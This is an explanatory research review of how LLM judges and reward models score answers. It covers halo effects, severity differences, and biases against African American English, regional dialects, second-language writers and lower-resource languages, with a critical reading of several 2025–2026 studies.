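Suppose a system understands tenants who write in Standard English and in African American English equally well, with a true average of 7 out of 10 for each group. Its answers to the first group are polished and deserve 9 for fluency. Its answers to the second group are as curt as "Depends on your lease" and deserve 5. A judge with a moderate halo might score understanding like this:

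> judged understanding = 0.8 × understanding + 0.2 × fluency

The Standard English group then gets 7.4 for understanding and the other group gets 6.6. The true gap is zero, but the evaluator sees a gap of 0.8 points in a column labelled "understanding".

The same judge could hide a real gap if the system gave better-written answers to the group it understood less well, as in the earlier hidden-gap example.

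In the score equation, halo is a style effect with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. Separate columns make it harder to notice, because the evaluator seems to have dealt with style already. Adjusting the understanding scores for the judge's fluency scores may not help either, because halo can also work in the other direction. When an answer misses the question, the judge may lower its fluency score as well as its understanding score. The adjustment would then remove part of a real gap in understanding.

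### Detecting halo

A high correlation between scores on two criteria doesn't prove a halo effect, since a system that understands a request easily may also write a better answer to it. Researchers therefore check whether a judge's scores on the criteria correlate more strongly than those of human raters who scored the same texts.

Evaluators can also change one quality of an answer and check whether the score for another changes. In the tenant example, they could rewrite the curt answer in smooth prose with the same content, and the understanding score should stay the same. The fluency score should not change if they instead replace the content with steps for paying on time, in equally curt prose. This is the more direct test, provided that each rewrite changes only the intended quality.

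### An audit of essay judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied the first approach to 12 LLM judges from four providers. The judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on five criteria that add up to 1,000 points. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English student essays, each already marked by two trained raters. Each judge scored each of its essays three times.

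Sunkavalli, an independent researcher, pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before data collection. However, the dated record is in Sunkavalli's own version-control system, so no outsider can confirm when it was written.

The judges differed most in severity. On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human marks on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. All 12 judges had similar correlations with the human marks, from 0.47 to 0.56, so an evaluator who chose a judge by correlation would not have noticed these differences. On the English essays, the judges' average scores covered 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained raters differed by about 1%.

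This severity wouldn't always cancel out when groups are compared. On two of the four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, which would shrink a gap between groups. The third set didn't show this pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

To measure halo, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. If a judge's residuals for one essay are high on every criterion, a general impression of that essay may have raised them all. The correlation between residuals on different criteria averaged 0.26 across the judges, ranging from 0.15 for two Claude models to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

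The pre-registered comparison suggested that judges have more halo than people. The trained raters' average was 0.15, and the judges exceeded it by slightly more than the required margin of 0.10. But the judges' figure came from Portuguese essays and the raters' from English ones, with different criteria. Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score two sets of English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and the result reversed:

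| English essays | Judges' halo: median (range) | The two human raters' halo |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 (0.07 to 0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

This doesn't show that people have more halo, because the same human raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model contained only human scores. The values probably jumped because the combined model had 11 judges and two people, so its estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflected the judges' scores. A person who liked an essay more than the judges did would have high residuals on every criterion, even if they had considered each one separately. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved and finds no credible evidence that judges have more halo than trained raters. This is only slightly reassuring, since trained raters may have a good deal of halo themselves.

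Asking for one score at a time seems to reduce halo. When six of the cheaper judges scored each criterion in a separate call, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. Sunkavalli added this test after the pre-registration, and it covered only 125 essays. An evaluator could ask about understanding in one prompt and fluency in another, although the judge would still see the same prose both times.

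Two of the pre-registered predictions failed. The first was that correcting for severity would change the ranking of judges by agreement with people. The ranking changed no more than chance could produce, though the test could detect only large changes. The second was that a new model version would change a judge's severity but not its agreement with people. Severity shifted in all five version changes, including a drop of 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, but agreement also shifted in four of them. If an evaluator scored one user group before such an update and the other after it, the change in the judge would create a gap between their scores even if both groups had been understood equally well.

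The audit is limited evidence about intent understanding because its judges rated students' essays instead of a chatbot's answers, and had to give scores without reasoning first. The data also don't include the writers' backgrounds, so they can't show whether severity or halo varies with, for instance, a writer's first language.

### Fluent answers about Igbo culture

A judge may also recognise good writing but be unable to tell whether the content is right. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 59 open questions about Igbo culture. One question was what lesson a proverb teaches about a child who hangs his bag at the height his hand can reach. The models answered in English and in Igbo, which has roughly 30 million speakers in southern Nigeria.

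A native-speaking linguist scored the answers from 0 to 2 on four criteria. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the other seven models' answers on the same criteria, which gave 1,238 answers with both sets of scores:

| Criterion | Meaning | Weighted kappa | Human mean | Judge mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic quality | Fluency and grammar | 0.83 | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Pragmatic proficiency | Suitability to the context | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.56 |
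| Epistemic fidelity | Factual and cultural accuracy | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Representational richness | Depth and nuance | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. If two raters agree on 80% of answers and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.5. Weighted kappa treats scores of 1 and 2 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 0 and 2.

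Kappa can be low even when raters often agree. The judge and the linguist gave the same score for epistemic fidelity 60% of the time, but the linguist gave at least 94% of the answers a 0, so almost any 0 from the judge would have matched, whether or not the judge had spotted a mistake. The judge's average score for accuracy was about ten times the linguist's.

Of the four criteria, pragmatic proficiency is the closest to intent understanding, because an off-topic answer gets a 0. For every model, the judge's average score for it was within 0.08 points of its average for linguistic quality. For example, the judge gave GPT-4o mini 2.00 on both, while the linguist gave it 2.00 for linguistic quality and only 1.02 for pragmatic proficiency. A halo effect could produce this pattern. However, the linguist's averages for pragmatic proficiency also followed linguistic quality closely, at about half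 the linguistic quality score for each of the seven models, so the two raters disagreed mainly about how high the pragmatic proficiency scores should be.

The judge's lack of knowledge may explain its accuracy scores better than a halo effect does. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated accuracy much lower than fluency, so it didn't simply give both the same score. When it answered the questions itself, the linguist rated only 26% of its explanations fully correct, and a model that doesn't know what a ritual means can't easily catch another model's mistake about it. Uzor and colleagues don't print the judge's prompt, so it is unclear whether the judge had the correct answers.

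The human scores have weaknesses too. They come from one person, who gave each answer the same score for epistemic fidelity as for representational richness. Uzor and colleagues argue that an inaccurate answer can't be rich, but an accurate answer can still be thin. The two lowest kappas therefore compare the judge with the same human scores and aren't two independent failures. Annotators also had instructions to choose the lower score when unsure, which may account for some of the tenfold difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations old, and a current judge might know more about Igbo culture.

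The study contains a plausible case of a fluency gap without an understanding gap. When the questions were in Igbo instead of English, linguistic quality fell significantly for five of the eight models, while accuracy showed no significant change for six. Accuracy was already close to zero in English, so it had little room to fall. A judge with a strong halo effect could still rate the models' cultural knowledge lower in Igbo. The published judge averages combine both languages, so they don't show whether the study's judge did this.

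### Verbosity and responsiveness

Apart from halo, a judge may also rely on something easy to observe, such as length, when the criterion calls for a more careful assessment. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) mainly asked whether chatbots' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. Three LLM judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rated 2,500 answers from 25 models on verbosity and four other traits, and 151 people rated 300 of those answers.

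Verbosity here meant adding material nobody had asked for, such as disclaimers and offers of further help. Across the 25 models, the judges' average ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. One interpretation is that the judges mostly reacted to length, while people considered whether the extra words were necessary.

Much of this difference may be noise, however. Each model's human score for verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31, where 1 would mean no random error. Even if people responded only to length, ratings this noisy would produce a correlation of about 0.56, the square root of 0.31. Dividing the observed 0.44 by 0.56 gives a corrected correlation of roughly 0.79, not far below the judges' 0.87. This estimate is rough because the reliability figure is uncertain, but judges and people probably differ less in how they treat length than the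 raw correlations suggest.

The results for responsiveness are more encouraging. This trait is closer to understanding because it includes how well a model adapts to and engages with the user. The judges' ratings of it hardly varied with an answer's length, formatting or exclamation marks, with correlations of at most 0.16 in either direction. Contreras didn't measure fluency, so smooth prose could still have raised the ratings.

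One warning sign was that the judges' responsiveness ratings correlated at 0.53 with the models' descriptions of themselves, whereas the human ratings correlated at only 0.18. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04, with no correction for multiple tests). If it is real, LLMs share an idea of what a responsive assistant is like that people don't hold, and adding a second LLM judge wouldn't expose the problem.

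### Whose intent does a goal-alignment scale measure?

On a goal-alignment scale, the judge directly rates how well an answer fits what the user probably wanted. On Peng's five-point version, a 5 means the audience, purpose, depth and format all match and the user could use the answer immediately. A 2 means the answer is generic and would take three or more follow-up prompts to fix. Because format and depth count towards the score, a change of style can raise it even without a halo effect.

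The rubric's example of a score of 3 is a literary essay given to a user who needed a decision framework. In the case about penalties, the judge gave a 2 to an essay with the same mismatch, so it didn't apply the scale as written.

Because the judge had to infer the intent behind short requests, its scores also depend on its assumptions about users. Peng gives the example of a business executive, who probably wants practical analysis rather than a general overview. If the judge made a similar assumption about tenants who mention paying late, it could give the polished answer a high score for meeting a goal that neither tenant had.

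A later experiment shows how this affects comparisons between groups. *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (Peng, 2026) used the scale on 3,240 answers to 60 tasks, each written in Chinese, English and Japanese. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, saw the task description and up to 8,000 characters of the answer. With single-sentence prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.72 in Chinese, 4.45 in English and 3.70 in Japanese. Gemini may have understood the English requests better, but the judge may equally have inferred different intents in different languages or scored the Chinese and Japanese answers more strictly. We cannot tell which explanation is right without an independent record of the intent.

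The differences between languages almost disappeared when the prompts spelled out details such as audience and purpose. Two of the structured formats averaged 4.98 out of 5 across all models and languages. Peng concludes that structured prompts convey intent almost regardless of language. Peng also warns that scores this close to the maximum could hide differences between the formats. They could hide differences between languages too.

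Neither study checked the scale against users. The experimenter supplied the tasks, so no user could say whether the judge had identified the right goal. For the first study, Peng asked 20 users of his own platform to recall how many follow-up prompts they had needed before and after adopting it. For the second, 50 people rated their satisfaction with answers to their own tasks, but most of those answers came from models outside the main experiment. The participants always tried the simple prompt first, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

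The first paper also reports that answers with higher goal-alignment scores needed fewer follow-up prompts (a correlation of -0.67). This only weakly supports the scale, because the rubric defines a low score partly by the number of follow-ups. The second paper discloses that Peng founded the company behind the platform.

A proper check would need users from every group in the comparison to write down what they want before they see an answer. It would then compare the judge's scores with the users' verdicts on whether they got what they wanted.

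## Do judges read non-standard dialects and second-language English less accurately?

Even a judge that isn't swayed by good writing has to understand the user's request. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that language models answer multiple-choice questions less accurately when the questions are in dialect, so a judge built on such a model probably misreads some dialect requests too. There is little direct evidence on this, and no 2026 study seems to have tested how accurately prompted judges score answers to requests in a non-standard dialect of English. The nearest evidence comes from reward models, models that rate dialect text for toxicity or tone, and a study of Bengali dialects.

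### Where the dialect appears

Dialect can appear in the request, in the answer or in both. When a speaker of African American English asks a chatbot about a late fee, usually only the request is in dialect. The chatbot is likely to reply in something close to Standard American English, as GPT-3.5 did. The judge then has to interpret the dialect in the request but rates only the chatbot's answer.

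If the system answers in the user's dialect, a judge that understood every word may still mark the answer down for bad grammar. Studies that put dialect only in the answer therefore provide little evidence about whether judges can read requests written in dialect. When the request and the answer are both in dialect, it is hard to tell whether a low score comes from misreading the dialect or from penalizing its style.

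### How misreading can raise or lower a score

Suppose another tenant writes, "I been paid him that fee. Can he still put me out?" In African American English, "I been paid him", with the stress on "been", means she paid him long ago. A reader who doesn't know the form might think she has been paying in instalments and still owes some of the money.

A system that understands her might reply that a landlord generally can't evict someone over a fee they have already paid, and that she should look for the receipt. If it misreads her, it might suggest asking for a written schedule for the remaining payments. A judge that misreads her in the same way would lose sensitivity by rejecting the first answer and specificity by accepting the second.

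A judge that misreads a dialect can make an improvement in the system look like a new gap between groups. Suppose that 20 of 100 requests from speakers of African American English contain a form that the judge always misreads, and that the judge makes no other errors. An old version of the system misreads those 20 requests in the same way and interprets the other 80 correctly, so the judge marks all 100 interpretations as correct. A new version interprets every request correctly, but the judge marks only 80 as correct. If both versions interpret all the requests in Standard English correctly, the true gap between the groups has fallen from 20 percentage points to zero, while the measured gap has risen from zero to 20.

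A judge that can't interpret a message might rely on how fluent or confident the answer sounds. Its scores for dialect speakers would then measure intent understanding less well, but they could be too high as easily as too low.

### Reward models and African American English

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 items from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each request with a preferred and a rejected answer. The items exclude programming questions, because changing words in code can break it. Software rewrote the requests and both answers in African American English, which the paper calls African American Language, using ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation.

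The 17 models gave the preferred answer the higher score on 70% to 89% of the original items. When the items were in dialect, this accuracy fell for every model, by 1 to 7 percentage points (4 on average). The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

Some of the new mistakes were serious. One model had correctly preferred a refusal in response to "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred an answer that gave a PIN. Another request was for help interpreting blood test results. The rules had nothing to alter in it, so only the answers changed, but the model still switched from a cautious answer to one that eagerly offered to review the results. Misreading the request can't have caused that switch. The accuracy test doesn't show how many mistakes came from changes to the request and how many from changes to the answers.

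Mire and colleagues also compared the scores themselves. They used Cohen's d, which expresses an average difference in standard deviations:

| Request | Texts compared | Result across the 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same dialect as the answer | Benchmark items in mainstream and African American English | Mainstream higher for all, d = 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Mainstream English | Answers in each dialect | Mainstream higher for all, d = 0.39 to 0.96 |
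| African American English | Answers in each dialect | Mainstream higher for all, d = 0.34 to 0.85 |
| None | 2,365 human-written pairs | From d = 0.65 in favour of African American English to d = 0.34 in favour of mainstream |

The first three rows all show bias in the same direction. Even when the request was in African American English, every reward model gave higher scores to mainstream answers, so a developer who trained a chatbot with one of these models would be steering it towards mainstream English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six open-weight chat models it tested also favoured Standard American English, even when the user wrote in African American English.

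Like any reaction to style, this preference creates a false gap between groups only if they receive answers in different styles, which here means that the system adapts to the user's dialect. If a user asked it to adapt, the system would lose points for doing what the user wanted.

### Rule-based translation and missing requests

The human-written pairs in the last row of the table, however, gave mixed results. Most of these pairs are a tweet in African American English and a human translation into mainstream English. Eleven of the 17 models leaned towards African American English, nine of them significantly. The other six significantly favoured mainstream English.

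The rewriting rules are one likely reason for the difference. Speakers of African American English helped validate both sets of rules. They rated the texts rewritten with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping their meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness. In the answer about blood tests, the rules turned "upload" into "uploat". Few people would write a formal medical answer this way in any dialect, and a reward model may treat the spelling as a typo. The large differences in the first three rows therefore probably overstate how much the models penalize the dialect as people write it. The 4-point fall in accuracy has the same weakness because it comes from the same texts. Adding a similar number of random misspellings to the mainstream versions would help show how much of the effect is due to dialect.

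The human-written pairs have a different problem. Their texts don't answer any request, so Mire and colleagues gave the reward models an empty one. Reward models are trained to score answers to requests, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how an empty request affects the score. A model might score a tweet higher than its translation because the tweet sounds livelier, which would be weak evidence of how it would score an explanation of a lease.

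Mire and colleagues also used a classifier to estimate how closely each of the same human-written texts resembled African American English. The results were less favourable on this measure, with nine of the 17 models giving lower scores to texts that resembled the dialect more. The human-written texts show that results from rule-translated text may not carry over to real writing, but not that reward models are free of dialect bias.

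Later work also found that the direction varies. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared reward models' scores for paired texts in Standard American and African American English. Eight of the ten models scored one dialect significantly higher than the other on average, but for every model, the higher-scoring dialect changed between some of the tasks. Words and word fragments found only in the African American English texts scored higher than those found only in the Standard American English texts. For one developer's models, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, changed the average gap from 0.41 in favour of Standard American English to 0.19 in favour of African American English. Adding a fixed number of points to one group's scores can't correct for such a bias, because the right number would depend on the model and the topic.

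### Prompted models that rate dialect text

Prompted models are closer to LLM judges, but most of the evidence on them concerns how they rate text written in dialect. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models, from nine organisations, rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone than texts in Standard American English, and rated their writers as less educated. The average gaps were 0.77 and 0.69 on the study's scales, and both were significant for every model. Eighteen of the 19 models also rated the dialect texts as more toxic, but the average gap was only 0.09.

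So the question an evaluator asks the judge seems to matter a great deal. A rubric that rewards a "professional" answer would penalise a system for replying in the user's dialect. A narrow question, such as whether the answer addresses the late fee, gives the judge less reason to consider how prestigious the wording is. However, the study didn't test questions about understanding.

The broadest comparison of varieties also used toxicity ratings. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) had three small open-weight models rate the same statements in 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups. The researchers created most of the varieties with machine translation or fixed rules. Only the Bengali of Dhaka came from a real speaker, who rephrased the statements aloud for speech recognition software to transcribe. The ratings treated as correct came from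 people who had read the English originals.

With ratings grouped into three levels, Mistral NeMo matched the human ratings for 63.5% of statements in standard English and 59.4% in African American English. For Aya-23, a multilingual model, the figures were 61.2% and 57.1%. In Finnish, NeMo matched 53.7% of ratings in the standard language and between 36.9% and 43.9% across 23 dialects.

Faisal and colleagues summarise such differences as dialectal consistency, which is 100% minus the average difference in accuracy between a standard variety and its dialects. The three models averaged 96%, but a judge can score well while being equally inaccurate on every variety. Aya-23 scored 99% for Finnish but matched only about 45% of the human ratings in both the standard language and the dialects. The measure also doesn't show the direction of the errors. A model that rated harmless dialect text as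 toxic could get the same score as one that missed real insults in dialect, although they would distort a comparison between groups in opposite ways.

The peer-reviewed version, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025), covers five models. It also found them sensitive to dialect, but describes low agreement with human ratings as the most persistent problem. In the earlier version, average agreement was only 49%.

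Other studies asked judges about the dialect itself, which could matter if a rubric covers whether a reply suits the user's way of writing. *DialectLLM* (2026) had LLM judges decide whether generated text used a dialect's features correctly. The judges did poorly even with human annotations as a reference, and the paper recommends treating their scores only as relative comparisons. In *DiaLLM* (2026), a judge based on Microsoft's Phi-4 broadly agreed with people about which answers were more typical of British or Indian English. However, each comparison used 50 human judgements from two annotators. Recognising a dialect is also easier than knowing what a phrase in it means.

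### A judge of Bengali dialects

In *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias*, Sami, Sumit and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing intent understanding. They wrote 400 questions in standard Bengali with the help of Gemini 2.5 Pro and produced versions in nine regional dialects, which native speakers corrected. Nineteen open-weight models then answered all the questions. The models were instructed to reply in standard Bengali, so only the requests were in dialect.

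The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw the question in both standard Bengali and dialect, with the model's answer to each version. It rated its agreement with five statements about the answer to the dialect question. One was that the model had understood the question and addressed it directly. The others covered accuracy, completeness, clarity and length, mostly in comparison with the answer to the standard question. A weighted sum of the ratings gave a score from 0 to 10.

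Scores were lower for dialects further from standard Bengali. They averaged 7.68 for Tangail, which is close to the standard, and 5.44 for Chittagong. The gap varied widely by model. Gemma 3 27B scored 9.22 for Tangail and 7.80 for Chittagong, while the 32B version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.43 and 1.20.

The judge saw the standard version, so its misreadings are less likely to have caused the gap. But the study can't show how well the judge would have read the dialects without that version.

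Sami and colleagues describe the score as a measure of lost comprehension, but understanding the question accounts for only 3 of the 10 points. An automatic rule also gives an answer zero on all five statements if it is a refusal or is mostly in a script other than Bengali. A model that understood a Chittagong question perfectly and answered it in English would therefore get zero for understanding. If this happened to an extra 10% of answers that would otherwise score 7.68, the average would fall by almost 0.8 points. The published averages don't separate such cases from real misunderstandings.

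The score also misses some failures, because a model that gives equally wrong answers to both versions of a question loses nothing for accuracy. Two answers to the same question can also differ by chance, and the researchers don't report what the judge would have given a second answer to the standard version, so it is hard to tell how much of the 2.32 points that Tangail lost is due to dialect. Chance alone is less likely to explain why Chittagong scored lower than Tangail, since it should affect both.

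One way the researchers validated the judge was to have it rate its confidence in each verdict from 1 to 5, then have people check 100 verdicts at each level. The checkers disagreed with some verdicts at levels 1 to 3, so human annotators re-examined every verdict at those levels. This safeguard is useful, but it depends on the judge reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. The paper doesn't say how often people agreed with the verdicts at levels 4 and 5, which stayed in the results.

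Two other LLM judges, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B, scored the same material. Their agreement with Gemini was 0.86 and 0.78 respectively, on a measure where 1 means identical scores. The judges could still share mistakes, and they all had the same standard Bengali text to help them.

The only published correlations with human scores concern a different task. Before the main experiment, Gemma and the larger GPT-OSS-120B rated how closely machine translations into five dialects matched human translations. Native speakers rated 125 of the same machine translations without seeing the judges' scores. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with theirs overall, ranging from 0.73 for the Mymensingh dialect to 0.19 for Noakhali. With only 25 translations per dialect, the exact figures are uncertain.

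One mistake shows how such a difference can arise. Noakhali speakers can spell their word for "one" in two ways that represent the same sound. A human rater gave a translation with the other spelling 10 out of 10, while Gemma gave it 7 and GPT-OSS gave it 6, although the prompt told both models to accept different spellings of the same sound. This is fairly direct evidence that a prompted judge can misread dialect even with detailed help. The dialect here was in the text being rated, but the same gap in knowledge could affect how a judge reads a request.

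### First-language bias in essay scoring

English learners may also phrase requests in ways that a judge misreads. Most of the evidence comes from essay scoring, in which a model rates the learner's own writing rather than an answer to the learner.

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B on 480 human-scored essays, then used it to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The essays included 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 first languages, and trained raters had placed each one in a low, medium or high band. Within each band, speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish received higher scores than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. On a scale up to 5, the European-language speakers scored 0.21 points higher among low-band essays, 0.33 higher among medium-band ones and 0.30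 higher among high-band ones.

These differences could change the result of a writer near the edge of a band. The model moved 52% of the low-band essays by European-language speakers into a higher band, but only 34% of those by East Asian-language speakers. The number of training essays from each language didn't explain the pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers had written about the same number, yet the model scored Korean speakers' essays relatively low and Spanish speakers' relatively high.

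But the bands are wide, and the model may have picked up real differences within them. For example, the high band includes both essays that deserve a 4 and essays that deserve a 5. Gayed says that the data can't rule out this explanation, and the published figures suggest it is a serious possibility. Across the 11 languages, the model's adjustment within bands correlates at about 0.94 with the share of essays that human raters placed in the high band. German speakers had the largest share and the largest positive adjustment, while Japanese speakers had the smallest share and tied with Korean speakers for the largest negative adjustment. An accurate model could produce this pattern, because groups with stronger writers would probably have better essays within each band too. So could a model that recognised a writer's first language and assumed that the writer was typical of the group.

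Gayed's model was trained specifically for the task. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) instead prompted GPT-4o to score 5,592 essays by US students from 1 to 6. Non-native English speakers wrote 561 of the essays. In a separate session, the model predicted whether each writer was a native speaker.

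When GPT-4o identified the writers' language background correctly, its average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. When its identification was wrong or uncertain, the error was 0.04 points smaller for non-native writers. In a regression on all six topics, errors for non-native writers were also larger when the model recognised them as non-native. The relationship was significant in the same direction for three topics, reversed for one and not significant for two.

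This doesn't prove that recognising a writer as non-native caused the errors. GPT-4o scored the essays in a separate session, without a label. The essays it recognised probably contained more features of second-language English, which could have made them harder to score whether or not the model identified the writer as non-native while scoring. Two thirds of the non-native writers' essays were also on a single topic, distance learning, which may have affected the errors. A larger average error doesn't necessarily mean lower scores, because scores that are too high also count as errors.

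However, Yang and colleagues cite a study by Yancey and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate short essays and found no significant variation in bias by first language. None of these results shows how large an error a judge would make when reading a learner's question about a late fee, because an essay scorer is supposed to react to grammar and word choice, whereas a judge of intent understanding should use the request only to work out what the user wanted.

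### Telling the judge which dialect it is reading

An evaluator might tell the judge which dialect a request is in to prevent misreadings, but this could backfire if the label brings stereotypes with it. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) described two writers to ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. One writer used standard German and the other a regional dialect such as Bavarian. The models saw either a sample of each person's writing or a statement of which variety each used. They then matched adjectives to the writers and made decisions about them, such as which one should apply for a job as a psychiatrist and which for farm work.

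All the models associated dialect writers with negative traits, such as being uneducated, both when the researchers named the dialect and when they showed a sample of it. Naming the dialect produced the stronger bias. *Who Speaks Matters* (2025) found the opposite in hate speech detection, where adding dialect features to a text changed the models' verdicts more often than adding a phrase that identified the speaker's linguistic background. Larger models' verdicts changed less often with either addition.

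The studies may disagree because their tasks differ. Bui and colleagues had the models choose between two people, which invites stereotyping, while a hate speech classifier labels a single text. A judge that scores one answer at a time is closer to the classifier in this respect, but neither study tested whether a dialect label changes scores for understanding. An evaluator can avoid using a label by giving the judge a standard English version of the request that a speaker of the dialect has checked. The judge is then given the fact that the tenant paid her fee long ago, but no information about who she is.

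## Do judges score low-resource languages too harshly or too generously?

Judges do both, depending largely on the scoring format. A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models, such as Yoruba. Judges that score one answer at a time have tended to give weak answers higher scores in languages with less training text than they do in English. Judges that choose between two answers pick the correct one less often in African languages than in European ones, and they often favour an English answer over one in another language. An evaluator who compares English speakers with Hindi speakers could reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot by changing the format.

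### Scoring one answer at a time

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* used RewardBench, the set of preferred and rejected answers that Mire and colleagues rewrote in African American English, together with translations into 22 other languages. Four prompted judges scored the answers from 1 to 5, and four reward models scored them on their own scales. The content was the same in every language, so an evaluator model that ignored language would have given each one about the same average. None of the eight did:

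| Language | Four LLM judges (1 to 5) | Four reward models (standardised) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Japanese | 3.46 | -0.14 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | -0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | -0.54 |
| Italian | 3.20 | -0.07 |

The LLM judges scored Hindi highest and Italian lowest of the 23 languages, with averages about half a point apart. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with a smaller share of the web pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive (a rank correlation of -0.81). This relationship was weaker for the LLM judges, whose scores fit a language's writing system about as well as its share of web pages. All ten languages that don't use the Latin alphabet ranked in the top 12, including Japanese, Russian and Chinese, which have plenty of text online.

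"Lower-resource" is also relative here. The paper classes all 23 languages as high- or mid-resource, and Hindi counts as high, so its results provide little evidence about a language like Yoruba.

The direction varied by judge. Aya Expanse 32B, a multilingual model, gave English the lowest average score of all 23 languages. M-Prometheus 14B, the only one of the eight that was trained for multilingual judging, gave English the fourth highest. An evaluator therefore can't use one judge's language bonus to predict another's.

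The researchers also tested two judges they call frontier models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. Both were most generous to languages such as Hindi and Hebrew, and they showed gaps of 0.55 to 1.28 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. But both are fairly small models from 2025, so it is unknown whether the strongest judges of late 2026 do the same.

The pointwise results are also limited to rejected answers. The researchers chose these because their scores were more spread out than those of good answers, which bunch near the top of the scale. The study therefore shows that judges are lenient towards weak answers in some languages, but it doesn't show that they are equally lenient towards good ones.

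One comparison with human raters also suggests that judges are too generous. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 leaned towards higher scores when human raters disagreed, most strongly in lower-resource languages and those without the Latin alphabet. The judge in the Igbo study rated accuracy far higher than the linguist did, which may be another example of leniency towards answers a judge can't check.

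### Why the usual check misses the bonus

Researchers often validate a judge by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. If a judge adds half a point to every Hindi answer, both answers in a Hindi pair rise equally and their order stays the same, so pairwise accuracy can't detect the bonus.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* describes this accuracy as above 90%, but the averages in its results range from 80% to 91%, depending on the model. Even these figures overstate the accuracy of the LLM judges, because ties count as correct and are common on a five-point scale. Under this rule, a judge that gave every answer a 4 would be 100% accurate.

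The bonus matters most when an evaluator uses a single pass mark to accept or reject answers. The researchers set each reward model's pass mark at its median score and counted how many answers passed in each language. On the harder chat questions, the highest and lowest pass rates among the languages differed by 43 percentage points. The average difference across all four question types was 33 points.

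The reward model Skywork-LLaMA ranked 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones correctly, but 23% of the English answers passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", the model correctly ranked, in both languages, an answer that challenged the premise above one that accepted it. But the answer that accepted the premise scored -4.51 in English, which failed, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, which passed.

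An evaluator who counts scores of 4 or 5 as "understood" applies the same pass mark to every language, so a judge that scores some languages more generously could distort those counts too.

### Does uncertainty make judges generous?

Judges give higher scores to answers in languages with less training text, even though models usually perform worse in those languages. The researchers suggest that judges have learned only roughly what good writing looks like in these languages, and so apply a lower standard.

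They tested this with a measure of how surprising a text is to the model behind each reward model. It adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives the answer's tokens:

> total surprise = −Σ log P(token | request and earlier tokens)

The translations share the same content, so a higher total should mean that the language is harder for the model. One Llama model's average total was 3,603 for English and 9,441 for Hebrew. Languages with higher totals got higher scores. The rank correlation was 0.81 with the four reward models pooled and between 0.35 and 0.67 for each model separately.

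These totals may be miscalculated, though. They average about 33 per token in English, while a model that guessed evenly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary would average about 12. If the totals were right, the model would have done much worse than guessing.

In a second test, which doesn't depend on token probabilities, the researchers had two of the LLM judges reason through each verdict five times and measured how far the five responses differed in meaning. Languages in which a judge's responses varied more also got higher scores, with correlations of 0.68 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.65 for Llama 3.1. This is better evidence for the uncertainty explanation, although a correlation across 23 languages can't show that uncertainty causes the higher scores.

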